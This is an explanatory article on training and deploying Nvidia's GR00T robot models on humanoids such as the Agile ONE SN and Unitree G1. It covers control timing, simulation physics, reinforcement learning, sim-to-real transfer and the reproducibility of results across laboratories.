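SONIC converts the intended movement into a code of 64 numbers, and the part that controls the joints works from this code. The movement can come from a person in a virtual-reality headset, a video or GR00T. On the G1, GR00T outputs the 64 numbers and 14 joint angles for the hands, 78 in all. The same arrangement on the ONE SN, which has 40 hand joints, would take 104 numbers per movement. Controlling every joint directly would take only 71, but GR00T would then have to learn how to balance. When Luo and colleagues had GR00T predict body poses instead of the code, its success rate at opening a pedal bin fell from 70 to 20 per cent.

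An attempt to copy a movement counted as a failure if the height of the robot's pelvis, hands or feet differed from the target by more than 25 centimetres. In one simulator, SONIC succeeded with 98.5 per cent of 7,016 recorded movements that were not in its training data. BeyondMimic, an earlier method, succeeded with 82.0 per cent, but it had learned from different data, which explains some of the gap. In another simulated comparison, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 walking and running tests, while OpenHomie, a specialised walking controller, did so in 86.

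On the physical G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each. The average position error was 25.7 millimetres, compared with 22.3 in simulation. The feet were much less accurate, with an error of 53.7 millimetres on the real robot and 29.0 in simulation. The test measured the pose relative to the robot's own body, so a robot that copied a walk perfectly but ended up 20 centimetres from the table would still have passed. For the cup, GR00T would have to detect that distance in the camera images and correct it.

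SONIC would need new training for the ONE SN, whose weight and proportions differ from the G1's. According to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026), Agility Robotics similarly used Nvidia's simulation software to train a whole-body model for its humanoid Digit, which works at sites of the logistics company GXO and the parts maker Schaeffler. Luo and colleagues warn that a robot controlled by SONIC may lose its balance in very fast movements, and say they did not formally examine safety or energy use over long periods.

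### Jetson Thor and Isaac OS

The Jetson Thor computer allows GR00T to run inside the robot. Nvidia advertises 2,070 teraflops, or 2,070 trillion calculations per second, but this figure assumes four-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, and networks with many zero parameters that the chip can skip. Without skipping zeros, Nvidia lists 1,035 teraflops at four bits and 517 at eight bits. The computer has 128 gigabytes of memory and draws between 40 and 130 watts.

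GR00T N1 is small for such a machine, taking up 4.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. With three camera images and a short instruction, about 200 tokens, the calculations should take only a millisecond or two at the eight-bit rate. Moving the parameters from memory to the processor takes much longer. The chip can read 273 gigabytes per second. For each chunk, it must read the vision-language part once (2.7 gigabytes) and the action part four times (6.9 gigabytes in total), which takes about 35 milliseconds. Four-bit parameters would cut this to about 9 milliseconds but might make the movements less precise. For a model of this size, memory speed therefore matters more than the 2,070 teraflops.

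Nvidia's measured speeds for GR00T on this computer are hard to interpret because the company does not define "output token" for a robot model. It lists 46.7 output tokens per second for N1 and 41.5 for N1.5, about two and a half times the speed of the previous Jetson. If a token is a whole chunk of movements, N1.5 needs 24 milliseconds to produce one. If a token is a single movement, a chunk of 16 takes 386 milliseconds.

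Several programs share the computer. Nvidia's software can divide the graphics processor into separate sections, so a sudden load on GR00T doesn't slow down the balance controller. The operating system also lets an urgent task interrupt a less urgent one.

Isaac OS connects these programs to the cameras and motors. 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia built it on Holoscan, its existing software for processing sensor data, and that it is meant to run the same way in simulation and on the physical robot. Its main advertised feature is deterministic timing, which means that every task finishes by its deadline. A controller that must act every millisecond can average 0.3 milliseconds per cycle and still miss its deadline about once a second if one cycle in a thousand takes 5 milliseconds. The announcements do not include figures for how much Isaac OS's timing varies. According to 杨, Hexagon Robotics and Bear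 Robotics already use Isaac OS with the Jetson Thor to develop robots.

### A timing budget for the cup

The clearest published time for GR00T on a Jetson Thor is for GR00T 2 Turbo, a lighter version of GR00T 2 for humanoids. 易 reports that it takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on a Unitree G1's computer, which allows eight predictions a second. The ONE SN's camera rate and the speed of its whole-body controller are unpublished, so the table assumes 30 images a second and 50 controller steps a second, the rate of SONIC's training data.

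| Process | Time per cycle | Cycles during one GR00T prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2 Turbo | 124 ms | 1 |
| Camera (assumed) | 33 ms | about 4 |
| Whole-body controller (assumed) | 20 ms | about 6 |
| Force control in the hands | 1 ms | 124 |

If someone moves the cup just after the camera takes an image, up to 33 milliseconds pass before the next one. GR00T then takes 124 milliseconds, the whole-body controller may add 20, and the motor controller adds one. The arm can therefore take up to 178 milliseconds to begin correcting its path, which is tolerable for a cup on a table.

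This would be too slow for balance. Suppose a push sets the robot's centre of mass, 0.7 metres above the floor, moving forward at 0.3 metres per second. If the robot does nothing, it tips like an upside-down pendulum. Its centre of mass moves only 0.6 centimetres in the first 20 milliseconds, but after 178 milliseconds it has moved 5.7 centimetres, a large part of the distance to its toes.

The difference is even greater in the hands. A finger that closes at 0.1 metres per second travels 12.4 millimetres during one GR00T prediction, more than enough to crush a paper cup. If the hands had to wait for GR00T, they would miss 123 of every 124 force corrections, so the programs have to run separately. GR00T sets targets for the fingers, and perhaps how firmly they should grip, and the hand controller follows the latest target until a new one arrives.

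This is also why GR00T outputs movements in chunks. A model that produced one movement every 124 milliseconds would leave the arm idle between movements. N1 took 63.9 milliseconds to compute a chunk on an L40, an Nvidia data-centre processor. The chunk lasted 133 milliseconds, so the next one was ready before the robot finished the first. However, the last movements in a chunk are based on an image that is already old.

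### Tests on physical robots

None of the published tests of GR00T used the Agile ONE SN. The most relevant independent study, *SO-101 Bench* (2026), tested an older version, GR00T N1.6, on the SO-101, a small and much simpler robot arm, with tasks such as placing an object next to another one or between two others. The researchers trained one policy only on real data for the physical arm and another only on simulated data for a digital copy, and compared the two over 906 matched episodes. They also manually sorted the failures into misunderstood instructions, failed grasps and bad placements. A laboratory could sort the ONE SN's failures in the same way. If the robot is told to pick up a red cup and picks up a blue one, the vision-language part is probably at fault, but if it drops the red cup, the cause could be the action part or the hand.

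The published success rates for GR00T 2, whose weights were due only in December, come from Nvidia. Nvidia tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. According to 易, the average success rate without any demonstration of the task was 40 per cent. Docca reports instead that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The two figures are easy to confuse, and the second sounds much better because it counts a task even if the robot succeeded only once.

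With one demonstration of each task, average success rose to 71 per cent, and with five it reached 95 per cent. The five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training took about half an hour on a single high-end graphics card. This may be the most useful result for a laboratory, if it holds on the ONE SN. But 95 per cent is still low for long jobs. If a job consists of ten such tasks and failures are independent, the robot completes it without an error only about 60 per cent of the time.

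Nvidia therefore also tested GR00T 2 under a slower reasoning model that plans the job, checks each result and intervenes when something goes wrong. In 100 attempts at assembling each of three kinds of toys, GR00T 2 succeeded 71 to 84 times alone and 97 to 98 times with the reasoning model. If the robot dropped the red cup, a system of this kind could detect the error and instruct GR00T to pick the cup up again.

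Other tests measured whether the model can learn from people or from other machines. After watching humans place and wet a filter paper in a funnel, a robot did the same in 65 per cent of attempts, without any recordings of a robot doing the task. A YAM robot arm learned to assemble a toy truck from people's demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, and succeeded 60 per cent of the time. These rates are too low for routine work but high enough to save a laboratory some of the hours spent steering a robot by remote control. In a test of 72 tasks on physical robots, the average share of each task completed rose from 50 to 70 per cent as Nvidia added more human video to the training.

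Nvidia claims that more human video doubled task completion for N1.7, the version Gasgoo expects in the ONE SN. This figure is only a ratio, and a doubling from 20 to 40 per cent would mean something very different for a laboratory than one from 45 to 90.

The tests closest to the ONE SN's intended use are older. Luo and colleagues connected GR00T N1.5 to SONIC on a Unitree G1, so that one system had to walk, balance and use its hands. They counted only complete successes.

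| Task | Demonstrations used for training | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an apple on a plate | 300 | 20 | 90% |
| Pick up a carrot | 3,900, for 13 objects | 20 | 75% |
| Pick up a scrubbing tool | 3,900, for 13 objects | 20 | 95% |
| Open a bin with the foot pedal | 200 | 10 | 70% |
| Pick up a can and throw it into the pedal bin | 1,000 | 10 | 60% |
| Put a drill in a box and carry it to a shelf | 300 | 10 | 70% |

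The can task was the hardest, because the robot had to walk to the table, pick up the can, walk to the bin and stand on one leg while pressing the pedal. Six successes in ten attempts are weak evidence, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent.

Docca says some companies are also trying out GR00T 2, including Nexuni for handling laundry, Foxconn for making servers, Siemens for various industrial uses and MicroAGI for swapping network cables. Docca gives no success rates for these trials.

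### Rival robot models

Google DeepMind also divides the work between a slow model and a fast one. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans tasks lasting several minutes, and a smaller action model that runs on the robot and can adapt to a new type of robot with a few hours of data. Its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports 96 per cent success in a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026) identifies the robots as Apptronik's Apollo 2 and gives the number of tasks as 200. This is better evidence of usefulness in a factory than Nvidia's toy assembly, but the robots and tasks were different, so it is hard to tell which model is better. GR00T has a practical advantage for research because it is open, while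 Google had offered its action models only to selected partners as of July.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In Anthropic's own tests on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, up from 27.6 for the previous version. 易 reports that Anthropic also showed the model controlling a real robot that unscrewed bottle caps and handled a Rubik's cube, but gave no success rates.

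Speed is still a problem for these models. In an Nvidia study from October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8 per cent of the tasks in RoboLab-120, another simulated test, and beat several specialised robot models. But it took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo. In that time, the force controller in a WUJI hand would run 18,560 times. A general model could decide which cup to fetch or detect that one has fallen, but it would need a faster model such as GR00T to move the hand.

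## How skills are trained in simulation and moved to the real robot

GR00T comes with general skills, but a laboratory that wants its robot to do a particular job has to train the model further. The company MicroAGI, for example, trains GR00T 2 to swap network cables in a server using a YAM robot arm, a task that combines a flexible object with a tight fit. Docca reports that MicroAGI's software agents set up and calibrate the simulated workplace, where the model practises by trial and error. Neither Agile Robots nor Nvidia has published a skill trained this way for the Agile ONE SN, so the evidence comes from other robots, mainly the Unitree G1.

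### Recording people at work

Training usually starts with recordings of the robot plugging in the cable while a person steers it by remote control. These recordings fit the robot exactly, but they take a long time to collect. One robot working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, produces at most 2,000 hours of recordings.

Nvidia hopes to replace much of this work with recordings of people. Its Human 1M dataset, announced on the same day as the ONE SN, contains video of many human activities from three synchronised viewpoints, with 3D hand tracking, according to 凤凰网. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, says the full dataset contains a million hours, of which Nvidia has released 100,000 to the public. 杨 adds that partners in the Cosmos Coalition, a group around Nvidia's world models, can use the full dataset. Neither company has said that buying a ONE SN makes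 a laboratory a partner.

One remotely steered robot would need 50 years to record 100,000 hours. But Nvidia used about four times as much human video to train GR00T 2, so a laboratory could not repeat that training with only the public part.

Recordings of people also lack some information a robot needs, such as force. A video of a thumb pushing a plug into its socket doesn't show whether the thumb pushes with 5 newtons or 30. Software also has to convert the movement of a human hand into angles for the 20 joints of a WUJI hand, whose fingers have different lengths and limits from human ones. The hand tracking in Human 1M makes this much easier than it would be with plain video. Laboratories can also film their own staff. Docca reports that Nvidia's EgoHand model reconstructs hand movements in three dimensions, and that the company's Video to Data workflow turns human video into demonstrations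 by a simulated robot.

### The simulated server and its physics

The robot next needs a simulated server to practise on. Nvidia announced a library of more than 2,000 simulation-ready assets alongside the ONE SN. These are 3D models of robots and factory equipment that include physical properties such as mass and friction. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. If the library has no suitable server, the laboratory has to model one, although Isaac Lab 3.0 lets AI agents do part of the scene setup.

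A physics engine calculates how everything in the scene moves. Isaac Lab 3.0 works with two engines, the older PhysX and the newer Newton. For a robot, such an engine solves an equation of this form at every time step:

*M* *a* + *b* = τ + *J*ᵀ *f*

Here *a* is the list of joint accelerations, *M* describes how the robot's mass resists them, *b* covers gravity and the effects of speed, and τ is the list of motor torques. The contact forces are *f*, and the matrix *J*ᵀ converts them into torques at the joints. The engine uses the accelerations to calculate the new speeds and positions, then moves on to the next step.

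The contact forces are the hard part. For two rigid surfaces with a gap *g* between them and a force *N* pressing them together, the engine has to find a solution in which

*g* ≥ 0, *N* ≥ 0 and *g* × *N* = 0.

The surfaces cannot overlap or pull on each other, and they push only when they touch. In the usual model, friction can then resist sliding with a force of up to μ*N*, where μ is the coefficient of friction.

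Suppose a network plug has 0.1 millimetres of clearance and approaches its socket at 0.1 metres per second, while the physics engine calculates a step every 5 milliseconds. The plug moves half a millimetre per step, so it can be well inside the socket wall before the engine detects contact. The engine then pushes it out, sometimes with an unrealistically large force, or lets it slip through. A policy may learn to exploit this and force the plug through the wall. Steps of half a millisecond would reduce the movement per step to 0.05 millimetres, but would need ten times as many calculations.

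Simplified shapes and materials cause further errors. To save time, physics engines often replace a complicated shape with a few simple blocks, which can close the opening of a small socket. The plug's plastic latch bends and clicks into place, which a rigid model can't reproduce. Real friction changes with speed, dirt and wear, while a simulator often uses one fixed value of μ.

Newton should help most with the cable. It can simulate cables, cloth and other soft objects, and hands with many joints, according to Docca. Nvidia says that most engines sacrifice either realism or speed, and that it designed Newton to offer both. In a published benchmark of camera-guided hand movements, Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX. Both the engine and the framework changed, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from Newton, and it doesn't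 measure realism. PhysX is still the default in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, according to Nvidia's *Release notes*.

### Practice in Isaac Lab

The simulated robot can now learn to plug in the cable by reinforcement learning, the method behind SONIC. Training looks for the policy parameters θ that maximise

*J*(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ ], with *t* = 0, 1, 2, …, *T*.

This is the sum from SONIC's training, with the same rewards *r*ₜ and discount factor γ, up to the last step *T* of the attempt. E is the average over many attempts, which differ in their starting positions and in the random variations the policy adds to its movements.

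The discount makes distant goals hard to learn. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward five seconds away counts for 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of an immediate one. A robot rewarded only when the plug clicks into place would also almost never earn that reward by chance. Developers therefore add smaller rewards for steps such as moving the plug closer to the socket and lining it up. They also need a penalty for excessive force, because a policy may otherwise learn to ram the plug in, which does no damage in simulation. Demonstrations help too, because a GR00T model that has already learned to bring the plug near the socket has much less left to learn.

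*GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Isaac Lab to teach a simulated Unitree G1 to handle objects. The reward for grasping had three parts. One encouraged lasting contact between the fingers and the object, another encouraged placing the thumb and index finger on opposite sides of it, and the third drew all the fingertips towards the point of contact. The reward applied only during the parts of a movement in which the hand was supposed to touch the object.

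The researchers ran 1,024 simulated robots on each of 64 graphics processors, or 65,536 at once, and updated the policy 30,000 times. If each robot takes 24 steps between updates, a common setting, the total is 47 billion steps. A single real robot taking 50 steps a second would need about 30 years to take that many.

Xie and colleagues updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method from 2017. After each batch of attempts, the program compares each action's result with the result predicted for that situation. It makes actions that did better than predicted more likely, and the others less likely. PPO limits each update because a policy that changes too much after one lucky batch can lose what it has already learned. With the usual limit of 0.2, the formula gives no added benefit for making a good action more than 20 per cent more likely.

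Isaac Lab 3.0 adds a library for applying this kind of training to large models such as GR00T. Sources disagree on when it was released. In March 2026, The Robot Report said the version was available in early access and named Agile Robots among the humanoid makers that used Isaac Lab. On 21 October, 凤凰网 reported that version 3.0 was generally available, and 华尔街见闻's *英伟达扩展Isaac机器人开发平台，推出人形机器人参考平台及新训练框架* also called it officially released. But on 9 November, The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) said Nvidia introduced it that day. Nvidia probably released the software in October and presented the same version to researchers at the November conference. Docca calls it the latest release and links to a finished version 3.0.0. Perhaps the final code appeared a little after the October announcement. Either way, the software will be ready before the robot.

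Laboratories with older Isaac Lab programs will have to adapt them. One change is the order of the four numbers in a quaternion, which describes how an object is turned. Isaac Lab used to put the number called *w* first. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab 3.0 Beta* explains the switch to the order both physics engines use, with *w* last. In the old order, (1, 0, 0, 0) describes an object that is not turned at all. In the new order, the same numbers mean a turn of 180 degrees, so a cup from an unconverted scene would start upside down.

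According to NVIDIA's *Migrating to Isaac Lab 3.0*, the new version also separates the physics engine from the rest of the framework, so a laboratory can train a policy with one engine and test it with another. If the robot plugs in the cable with PhysX but fails with Newton, it may have learned a quirk of PhysX. Simulated tests are easy to repeat. At a success rate of 90 per cent, 1,000 simulated attempts give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 13 points for 20 attempts on a physical robot, although the smaller margin applies only to the simulated server.

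### What a world model adds

In a physics engine, someone has to enter the shape, weight and friction of every object. A world model is a neural network that has learned from video how scenes change. It generates the next images from the previous ones and sometimes a planned action, and can show a cable sagging without being given its weight.

Nvidia's current world model is Cosmos 3. According to Pipeline, it generates artificial scenes, interprets images and simulates actions. Its main use in training is to vary the data. From one recording of a cable and a server, it could produce versions with dim light, a scratched panel or a tangle of other cables. NVIDIA (2026) recommends Cosmos for situations that are expensive to film, such as rare defects and incidents at night, and describes how a coding agent can use it to generate and label such data from two prompts.

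A world model learns what usually looks right, but it has no equations that stop solid objects from overlapping, so its video might show a plug merging into its socket. The video also contains no contact forces. For cable insertion, a world model is therefore more useful for generating images than for practicing pressing and pushing.

Along with the ONE SN, Nvidia announced three open-source workflows for the DGX Station, its deskside computer for AI development. One improves GR00T 1.7 by reinforcement learning, and another trains dexterous hand skills in simulation. The third uses OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra to post-train Cosmos, which then generates synthetic data, 凤凰网 reports. Rojas writes that the workflows combine Astra with Isaac and Cosmos to speed up data generation, training and evaluation. The press accounts give few details of what Astra does. It may choose and label the examples on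 which Cosmos trains, as the coding agent does in Nvidia's other Cosmos workflow. If so, Astra's mistakes about what a picture shows could end up in the robot's training data.

GRAIL shows how a world model and a physics engine can work together. Xie and colleagues placed a 3D model of an object in a simulated room, next to a human figure with the robot's proportions, and rendered one picture. A video model, such as Kling, then generated a video of the figure picking up the object. Because the researchers had built the room, they already knew the object's exact size and the camera's position, which normally have to be estimated from the video. Their software used these measurements to reconstruct the movement in 3D and converted it for the Unitree G1. Finally, the simulated robot practised the movement in Isaac Lab, which applies the laws of physics.

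This method produced more than 20,000 sequences of lifting, carrying, pushing, sitting and climbing, without an actor or a remotely controlled robot. On a test set of 20 everyday objects, a simulated human figure could follow the generated movements 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 24.0 per cent for the best of three earlier methods.

The method would need changes for a cable, because it describes the object in each picture by one position and one orientation. That is enough for a tea box but not for something that bends. Xie and colleagues also note that reconstruction gets worse when a hand hides much of the object, which happens when someone grips a plug. They had to discard a considerable share of the sequences.

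### From the simulated robot to the physical one

A policy that has practised with only one simulated robot can come to depend on that robot's exact weight and motors. Developers therefore vary the simulation at random, a technique called domain randomisation. Each of the thousands of simulated robots gets slightly different values for its weight, friction, motor strength and camera position, and the training maximises the average score

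E_ξ[ *J*(θ, ξ) ],

where ξ stands for one set of these values. For the ONE SN, a laboratory could vary the weight from 34 to 43 kilograms, the range of the published figures. But a wider range has a price. If a policy has to work both on ice and on rubber, it will probably take short, careful steps on both.

Measuring the real motors makes a narrower range possible. A researcher sends a series of commands to the robot's elbow, records how it moves, and adjusts the friction, strength and delay of the simulated motor until the simulated elbow moves the same way. Delay alone can make the robot miss a socket when inserting a plug, because a hand moving at half a metre per second travels one centimetre in 20 milliseconds. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on the framework, lists tools for modelling motors and for domain randomisation, and covers sensors that run at different speeds. The laboratory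 can then post-train the policy on recordings from the physical robot, which include errors that nobody thought to simulate.

To measure how much of the gap remains, researchers have to run the same test in simulation and on the physical robot. *SO-101 Bench* did this for a small robot arm and its digital copy. For a humanoid, the SONIC tests on the Unitree G1 come closest. Success rates were nearly the same in both settings, but the average position error was 15 per cent larger on the physical robot, and the error of the feet was 85 per cent larger. The larger foot error fits the weakness of contact models, because the feet touch the ground, but small errors in the hip, knee and ankle also add up at the foot.

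Xie and colleagues tested whether policies trained without real-world data would work on the real G1. They trained one policy to pick up five kinds of object, using 200 generated sequences for each kind, and another to climb stairs. Both policies used images from a colour camera on the robot's head. The researchers randomly varied the appearance of the simulated scenes and matched the simulated camera to the real one.

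| Test on the Unitree G1 | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| SONIC: copying recorded movements | 98.5% of 7,016 | 123 of 124 (99%) |
| SONIC: average position error | 22.3 mm | 25.7 mm |
| SONIC: position error of the feet | 29.0 mm | 53.7 mm |
| GRAIL: following movements with objects | 81.4% (124 movements) | not tested |
| GRAIL: picking up the five training objects | no matching test | 84% (50 attempts) |
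| GRAIL: picking up five new objects | no matching test | 80% (50 attempts) |
| GRAIL: climbing stairs | no matching test | 90% |

GRAIL's success rates in simulation and on the real robot aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests. In simulation, where the success rate was 81.4 per cent, the policy received the exact position of the object and had to carry out many kinds of movement, including some with boxes and carts. An attempt counted as a success if the object stayed within 20 centimetres of its intended path on average. On the real robot, where the success rate was higher, the policy had to find the object in a camera image but only had to pick it up.

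The real results are still impressive, because the robot had never practised with a physical object. They vary a lot by object. The robot picked up the cube and the tea box in all ten attempts, the apple in six, and a lint roller, which was not in the training data, in five. With 50 attempts, the true average success rate for the training objects could plausibly be between 71 and 92 per cent. The drop from 84 to 80 per cent for new objects amounts to only two attempts.

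GRAIL also suggests that a good whole-body controller is not enough on its own to handle objects reliably. Without the part Xie and colleagues had added for objects, SONIC copied the body movements slightly more accurately, but its success rate in the simulated object test fell from 81.4 to 39.7 per cent.

The results transfer only partly to the ONE SN. GRAIL's policy could only open or close each hand, using fixed positions for its seven joints, while a WUJI hand has 20 joints that move independently. Opening and closing the hand is enough to pick up a tea box, but holding a plug by its sides while pressing down the latch requires separate control of the fingers. The G1 also sent its camera images to a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, which returned commands ten times a second. The ONE SN's Jetson Thor would have to do this work for the robot to move around without a fast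 connection to another computer.

### Learning from mistakes

Even a well-trained robot sometimes misses the socket. In a method called DAgger, a person watches the robot, takes over when it makes a mistake and shows it how to recover. The laboratory then trains the policy on these corrections. This is efficient because the new data come from the situations in which the robot fails.

A policy that sees only the present has trouble using such lessons. If a drill has just missed a screw, the picture may look much the same as after a success. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, saw robots in this situation go on to the next step as if nothing had happened. The researchers, from Nvidia, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin, gave GR00T N1.7 a memory of more than four minutes by adding small networks to its action part that keep learning while the robot works. After each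 step, the weights *W* of such a network change according to

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − η ∇‖*f*(*K*ₜ) − *V*ₜ‖².

*K*ₜ and *V*ₜ are two sets of numbers that the model computes from what the robot is seeing and doing. The small network *f* learns to predict *V*ₜ from *K*ₜ. ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. The weights thus store a compressed record of what has happened so far. The number of weights stays the same, so the robot doesn't slow down as a job gets longer.

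Jiang and colleagues tested this on a pair of YAM arms at a table. The arms didn't have to balance, so the results don't cover walking or standing, but they are relevant to how a humanoid uses its arms at a bench. They are unusually relevant to the ONE SN because they include plain GR00T N1.7, the version that Gasgoo expects in the robot. The results table gives the attempts in which the arms finished the whole job.

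| Job | Average length | Real training data | GR00T N1.7 | With RoboTTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a toy car | 2 minutes | 8 hours | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Build an electrical circuit | 1 minute | 6 hours | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Build a toy in ten stages | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

These figures are a reason for caution about GR00T 2's 95 per cent success with five demonstrations, because the older model had hours of data for each job and still rarely finished. The circuit task comes closest to plugging in a cable, because the parts have to snap together. The researchers also tested it with layouts that the robot had not practised, and the memory made a large difference there. But the robot finished the longest job in only two of ten attempts, and a memory of only one earlier image lowered the average score for partial completion of the toy car from 57 to 39.5 per cent.

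With the memory, the robot could also learn from a single video. After a person built a circuit by hand in front of the cameras, the robot built the same one in six of ten attempts, even though its written instruction was the same for every circuit. With a competing type of memory, it failed all ten attempts.

Jiang and colleagues recorded 100 attempts at the toy car in which a person stepped in to correct the robot. Training the two models with a memory only on what the person did improved performance by an average of 13 per cent. When the models could also take in the robot's mistakes, while still learning to copy only the person, performance improved by 33 per cent. Plain GR00T N1.7 gained nothing from the mistakes. A laboratory that corrects a ONE SN at the server rack should therefore keep the whole recording, including the missed socket, even if its current model can use only the corrections.

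## What a preconfigured robot offers research laboratories

Before a laboratory can teach a humanoid to plug in a cable, it has to get the arms, hands, cameras and computer working together. Agile Robots and Nvidia want to sell the ONE SN with much of this work already done. Spencer Huang, Nvidia's product director for robotics, told Reuters that a standard configuration could save researchers two or three months of integrating separately purchased parts. According to the launch material, the robot would cut set-up time from weeks to days.

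The two figures probably refer to different jobs. Huang was talking about parts from several suppliers. Gasgoo links the shorter set-up to the robot's ready-made simulation models, while EconoTimes links it to the connection between the tools for data collection, simulation, training and deployment. Both figures are sellers' estimates, and neither comes with a timed comparison. A fair test would give one team a ONE SN and a similar team separate parts, and time how long each takes to achieve a first successful grasp.

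Three months is about 6 per cent of a four-year doctorate, but a laboratory saves it only once. The saving also depends on what the laboratory already has. A group with a working Unitree G1 would save no time by switching and would have to adapt its programs to a new body.

### The work before the first experiment

Some of the set-up work is writing drivers, the programs that turn general commands into signals for a particular motor or camera. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes a custom control program for a G1, written with Unitree's software kit. A laptop calculated new target angles 50 times a second, and controllers in the robot corrected the motors 500 times a second.

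Each joint also needs a stiffness setting, the *k* in the spring-and-damper formula. The researchers used Unitree's defaults, such as 300 newton-metres per radian for the knee and 40 for the ankle. At 300, an error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) produces a torque of 30 newton-metres. Anyone who builds a robot from separate parts has to find these values by trial and error, and a joint may shake if its value is too high. A laboratory with a ONE SN would still need to be cautious, since even with a finished robot and the maker's settings, the researchers checked every movement in simulation first and kept the robot attached to a gantry during the real tests.

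Calibration establishes exactly where each camera sits. For a wrist camera, the usual method is to move the hand to many positions while the camera films a fixed marker. Between any two positions, the joint angles show how the hand moved (*A*), and the images show how the camera moved (*B*). The unknown mounting of the camera on the hand, *X*, has to satisfy

*A* *X* = *X* *B*,

where each letter stands for a matrix that describes a shift and a rotation. Software then finds the *X* that best fits all the measurements. If *X* is wrong by one degree, an object 30 centimetres from the camera appears about 5 millimetres from its true position. Agile Robots could do this in the factory, though it has not announced that it will. A hard fall or a replacement camera would change *X*, and the laboratory would have to calibrate the robot again.

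The sensors' clocks have to be synchronized as well. If the robot turns its head at 60 degrees a second and the camera's time stamps are off by 30 milliseconds, the software uses the wrong head angle and misplaces a cup 60 centimetres away by almost 2 centimetres. Such errors are hard to find because they disappear when the robot stands still.

Finally, the laboratory needs a simulated robot that matches the real one. The ONE SN comes with models in two formats, URDF and USD. URDF is a text format that lists a robot's parts, joints and weights, and many simulators can read it. USD describes whole 3D scenes and is the format Nvidia's simulators use.

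Even with a correct model of the robot, the training code can contain values meant for a different one. *PhySA* (2026), a paper on making humanoids walk more smoothly, gives an example from a simulated G1. The training program rewarded the robot for staying upright, defined as a height of at least 1.1 metres. That suited the standard simulated humanoid the program was written for, but the G1's standing height by the same measure is only 0.793 metres. The robot never received the reward and lost ten points at every step, however well it walked. The researchers fixed this with one line of code that set the limit at 0.610 metres. If many laboratories use the same robot, only one of them has to find a mistake like this.

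A preconfigured robot mostly shortens set-up, and much of the work comes after that, although Huang told Reuters that researchers would benefit from something "already 80% of the way there". In NVIDIA's walk-through for GR00T 1.7, the user builds a simulated scene, steers the robot by remote control to record demonstrations, converts the recordings to a common format, post-trains the model and tests the result. The example task is to move an apple onto a plate on the same shelf, which doesn't require the robot to walk.

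### Does the same robot give the same results?

The second argument for a reference platform is that laboratories can compare their results. *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)* (2024) calls an experiment "repeated" if the same laboratory runs it again under the same conditions, and "reproduced" if another laboratory does so with the same robot configuration. Two laboratories that buy the same robot share its configuration, but they still have to match the lighting, the table and the objects.

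Even two copies of the same robot differ slightly. *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents* (Tani, Daniele and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements of this with Duckiebots, small two-wheeled robots that drive through a model town using a single camera. In nine runs of the same program on one robot, the distance from the centre of the lane had a standard deviation of 1.3 centimetres. When three robots ran the program three times each, the standard deviation rose to 3.4 centimetres, and the variation in direction rose from 2.8 to 5.2 degrees.

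If the variation between runs and the variation between robots are independent, their squares add up:

3.4² = 1.3² + *d*², so *d* ≈ 3.1 centimetres.

By this estimate, differences between the copies account for about 85 per cent of the total variance. The system checks each robot's assembly, calibration and sensors before an experiment, so broken parts alone don't explain the differences.

Tani and colleagues also ran the program six times each at ETH Zurich and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, with one robot at each. The standard deviation was 2.5 centimetres, less than for the three robots in one laboratory, but with so few robots the difference could easily be chance.

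Duckiebots are cheap, and Agile Robots presumably builds the ONE SN more precisely. But the ONE SN has 71 joints, while a Duckiebot has two driven wheels, and small errors can add up along an arm. If one laboratory reports 80 per cent success and another 70 per cent with the same method, a looser wrist or a shifted camera might explain the gap. Tani and colleagues recommend testing on several copies of a robot and reporting both the average and the spread, but few universities will be able to afford three humanoids.

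*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper way to deal with the problem. Seven universities used DROID, a shared set-up with a Franka Panda arm, a simple gripper and standard cameras. (Agile Robots now owns the arm's maker.) Each evaluator chose a task, ran two policies one after the other on the same robot without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. Any peculiarities of the arm therefore affected both policies.

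The researchers then turned 612 such comparisons into a ranking. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy a strength θ and calculates the chance that policy A beats policy B as

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

If policy A's strength is 1 higher than policy B's, A should win 73 per cent of the comparisons. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because a task that is too easy or too hard reveals little about either policy.

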